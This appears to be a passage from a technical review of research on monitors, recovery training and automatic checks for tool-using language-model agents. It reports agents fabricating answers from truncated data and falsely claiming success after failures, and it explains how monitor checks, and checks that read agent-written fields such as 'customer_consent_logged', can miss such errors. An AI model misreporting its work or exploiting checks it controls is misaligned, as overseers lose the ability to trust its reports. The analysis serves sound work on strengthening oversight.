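In one example from the paper, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The correct total was $48,750, but a truncated read returned only half the rows, and the agent reported $32,000. The monitor's four checks would not catch this error:

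- Recomputation adds up the rows that the agent received and also gets 32,000.
- Grounding has no reason to reject a total that recomputation has confirmed.
- Restatement doesn't apply, because the answer contains a clear value.
- The drift check finds that the agent answered the right question. Its prompt also tells the language model not to judge the arithmetic.

The monitor wouldn't have intervened earlier either, because it starts reviewing steps only after an error. In 224 of the 324 monitored runs with partial data, it never acted.

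The results for different faults show the same weakness. With partial data, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check the rate was 40.7%. The other eight faults usually produced a noticeable error, and the published percentages imply that the monitor roughly halved their combined fabrication rate, from about 13.5% to 6.9%. Partial data accounted for about a third of all fabrications without the monitor and almost half with it.

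A completeness check has to compare the rows received with a count that doesn't come from the truncated output. In this case, the monitor could query the database for the table's row count. That would probably have worked in RetryRealistic, because a count is a single row, which the fault couldn't shorten. For a simulation, code can compare the simulated time with the time requested. But the partial-data fault also seems to have changed numbers in some web responses instead of removing rows, and a count can't detect that.

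### Training agents to recover

Vuddanti and colleagues trained language models to recover from failed calls. They took records of agents using tools, inserted errors and had GPT-5 write the steps that a good agent would take next. This gave more than 50,000 examples, of which about 80% included a failure. Training minimised

L(demonstrations) + λ × L(recovery steps)

where each L measures how poorly the model predicts that part of the text, and λ sets how much extra weight the recovery steps receive. When an error occurs in use, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 known errors and follows the recovery action listed for it.

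The table shows the percentage of failures each agent recovered from. CRITIC, a rival method, reviews each call after the agent makes it.

| Backbone model | Original model | CRITIC | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

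Training helped every model, but without the lookup PALADIN did worse than CRITIC each time. CRITIC also had access to listed recovery actions, though only 70% of the time. Much of PALADIN's lead may therefore come from the list. A fairer comparison would give the original models the full list without training, and would also be much easier to set up.

The test also favoured PALADIN because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that specified the expected recovery. An agent trained to follow the same guidelines should score well, whether or not its recoveries would work on real tools. Vuddanti and colleagues also claim that PALADIN handles unfamiliar errors, but most of their numbers for this match their main results after rounding, so the figures don't look like a separate measurement.

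PALADIN also reduced false claims of success. With Gemma-3-12B, agents falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures, compared with 71% for the original model.

One of the listed recovery actions, using a lenient parser, could make a failure harder to detect. If a response isn't valid JSON, the agent should retry, then use a lenient parser or another tool if the problem continues. Vuddanti and colleagues note that such responses are often truncated. A lenient parser may turn a truncated list of 50 predictions into a valid list of 30. The agent then gets no error, only partial data, the fault that led to the most fabrication in RetryRealistic.

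Agents in Gupta's tests completed 78 of 80 tasks despite receiving partial responses. But the tests checked only the final state of the software, such as whether a flight was booked. The result may not hold for tasks like reporting a total, because an agent can book the right flight from a shortened list but needs every row to calculate a total.

### What a checker can verify

Someone also has to decide which requirements code can check and which need judgement. Code can easily check that a result contains 50 predictions, but not that a domain model suits the user's question. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can tell the two kinds of requirement apart. Four models from three companies sorted 832 requirements, including some from the EU AI Act, financial guidance and the rules of an AI agent that handles credit.

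The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on legal text. On the credit agent's 73 requirements, all four tended to overstate what code could check. Of the 24 requirements that counted as needing judgement, they assigned between 29% (Claude Opus) and 71% (GPT-4o) to code, and a newer reasoning model assigned 92%. These percentages are rough because 24 is a small number and the original rules called for both code and judgement in 20 of those requirements.

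Overstating what code can check is the more dangerous error, because the code may approve something that nobody has assessed. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent had written. An "inside applicability domain" field would have the same problem if the agent filled it in. The check should instead read the similarity score that the wrapper calculated.

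Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. All four models agreed that code could check 41 of the credit agent's requirements, but they were wrong about seven of them.

Rhodes also compared the results of automatic checks with the verdicts of a language model acting as a judge, though a check can match the judge's verdicts and still share its mistakes. Of the 43 checks that passed this test, 79.1% covered requirements that code could settle. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case. Among the other 27, 66.7% covered requirements that code could settle, only slightly more than the 62.2% for all requirements on which the judge's verdict varied.

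Rhodes's own method accepts a check only if it meets three conditions:

- It reads data that the agent can't change.
- Its verdict changes when the relevant data change.
- Its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.

The method accepted checks for 20 of the credit agent's requirements, but three of those requirements needed judgement, so its accuracy was 85.0%. Accuracy was 82.9% when all four models agreed, so the improvement may be due to chance. The method can also accept a check that covers only part of a requirement, as it did for a rule with three parts when the check covered one.

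Recomputation has the same limitation in the revenue example, where it checks the addition but not whether every row is present. The developer of a domain model's wrapper can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance which requirements to check in code, rather than leaving the agent to decide during a task.
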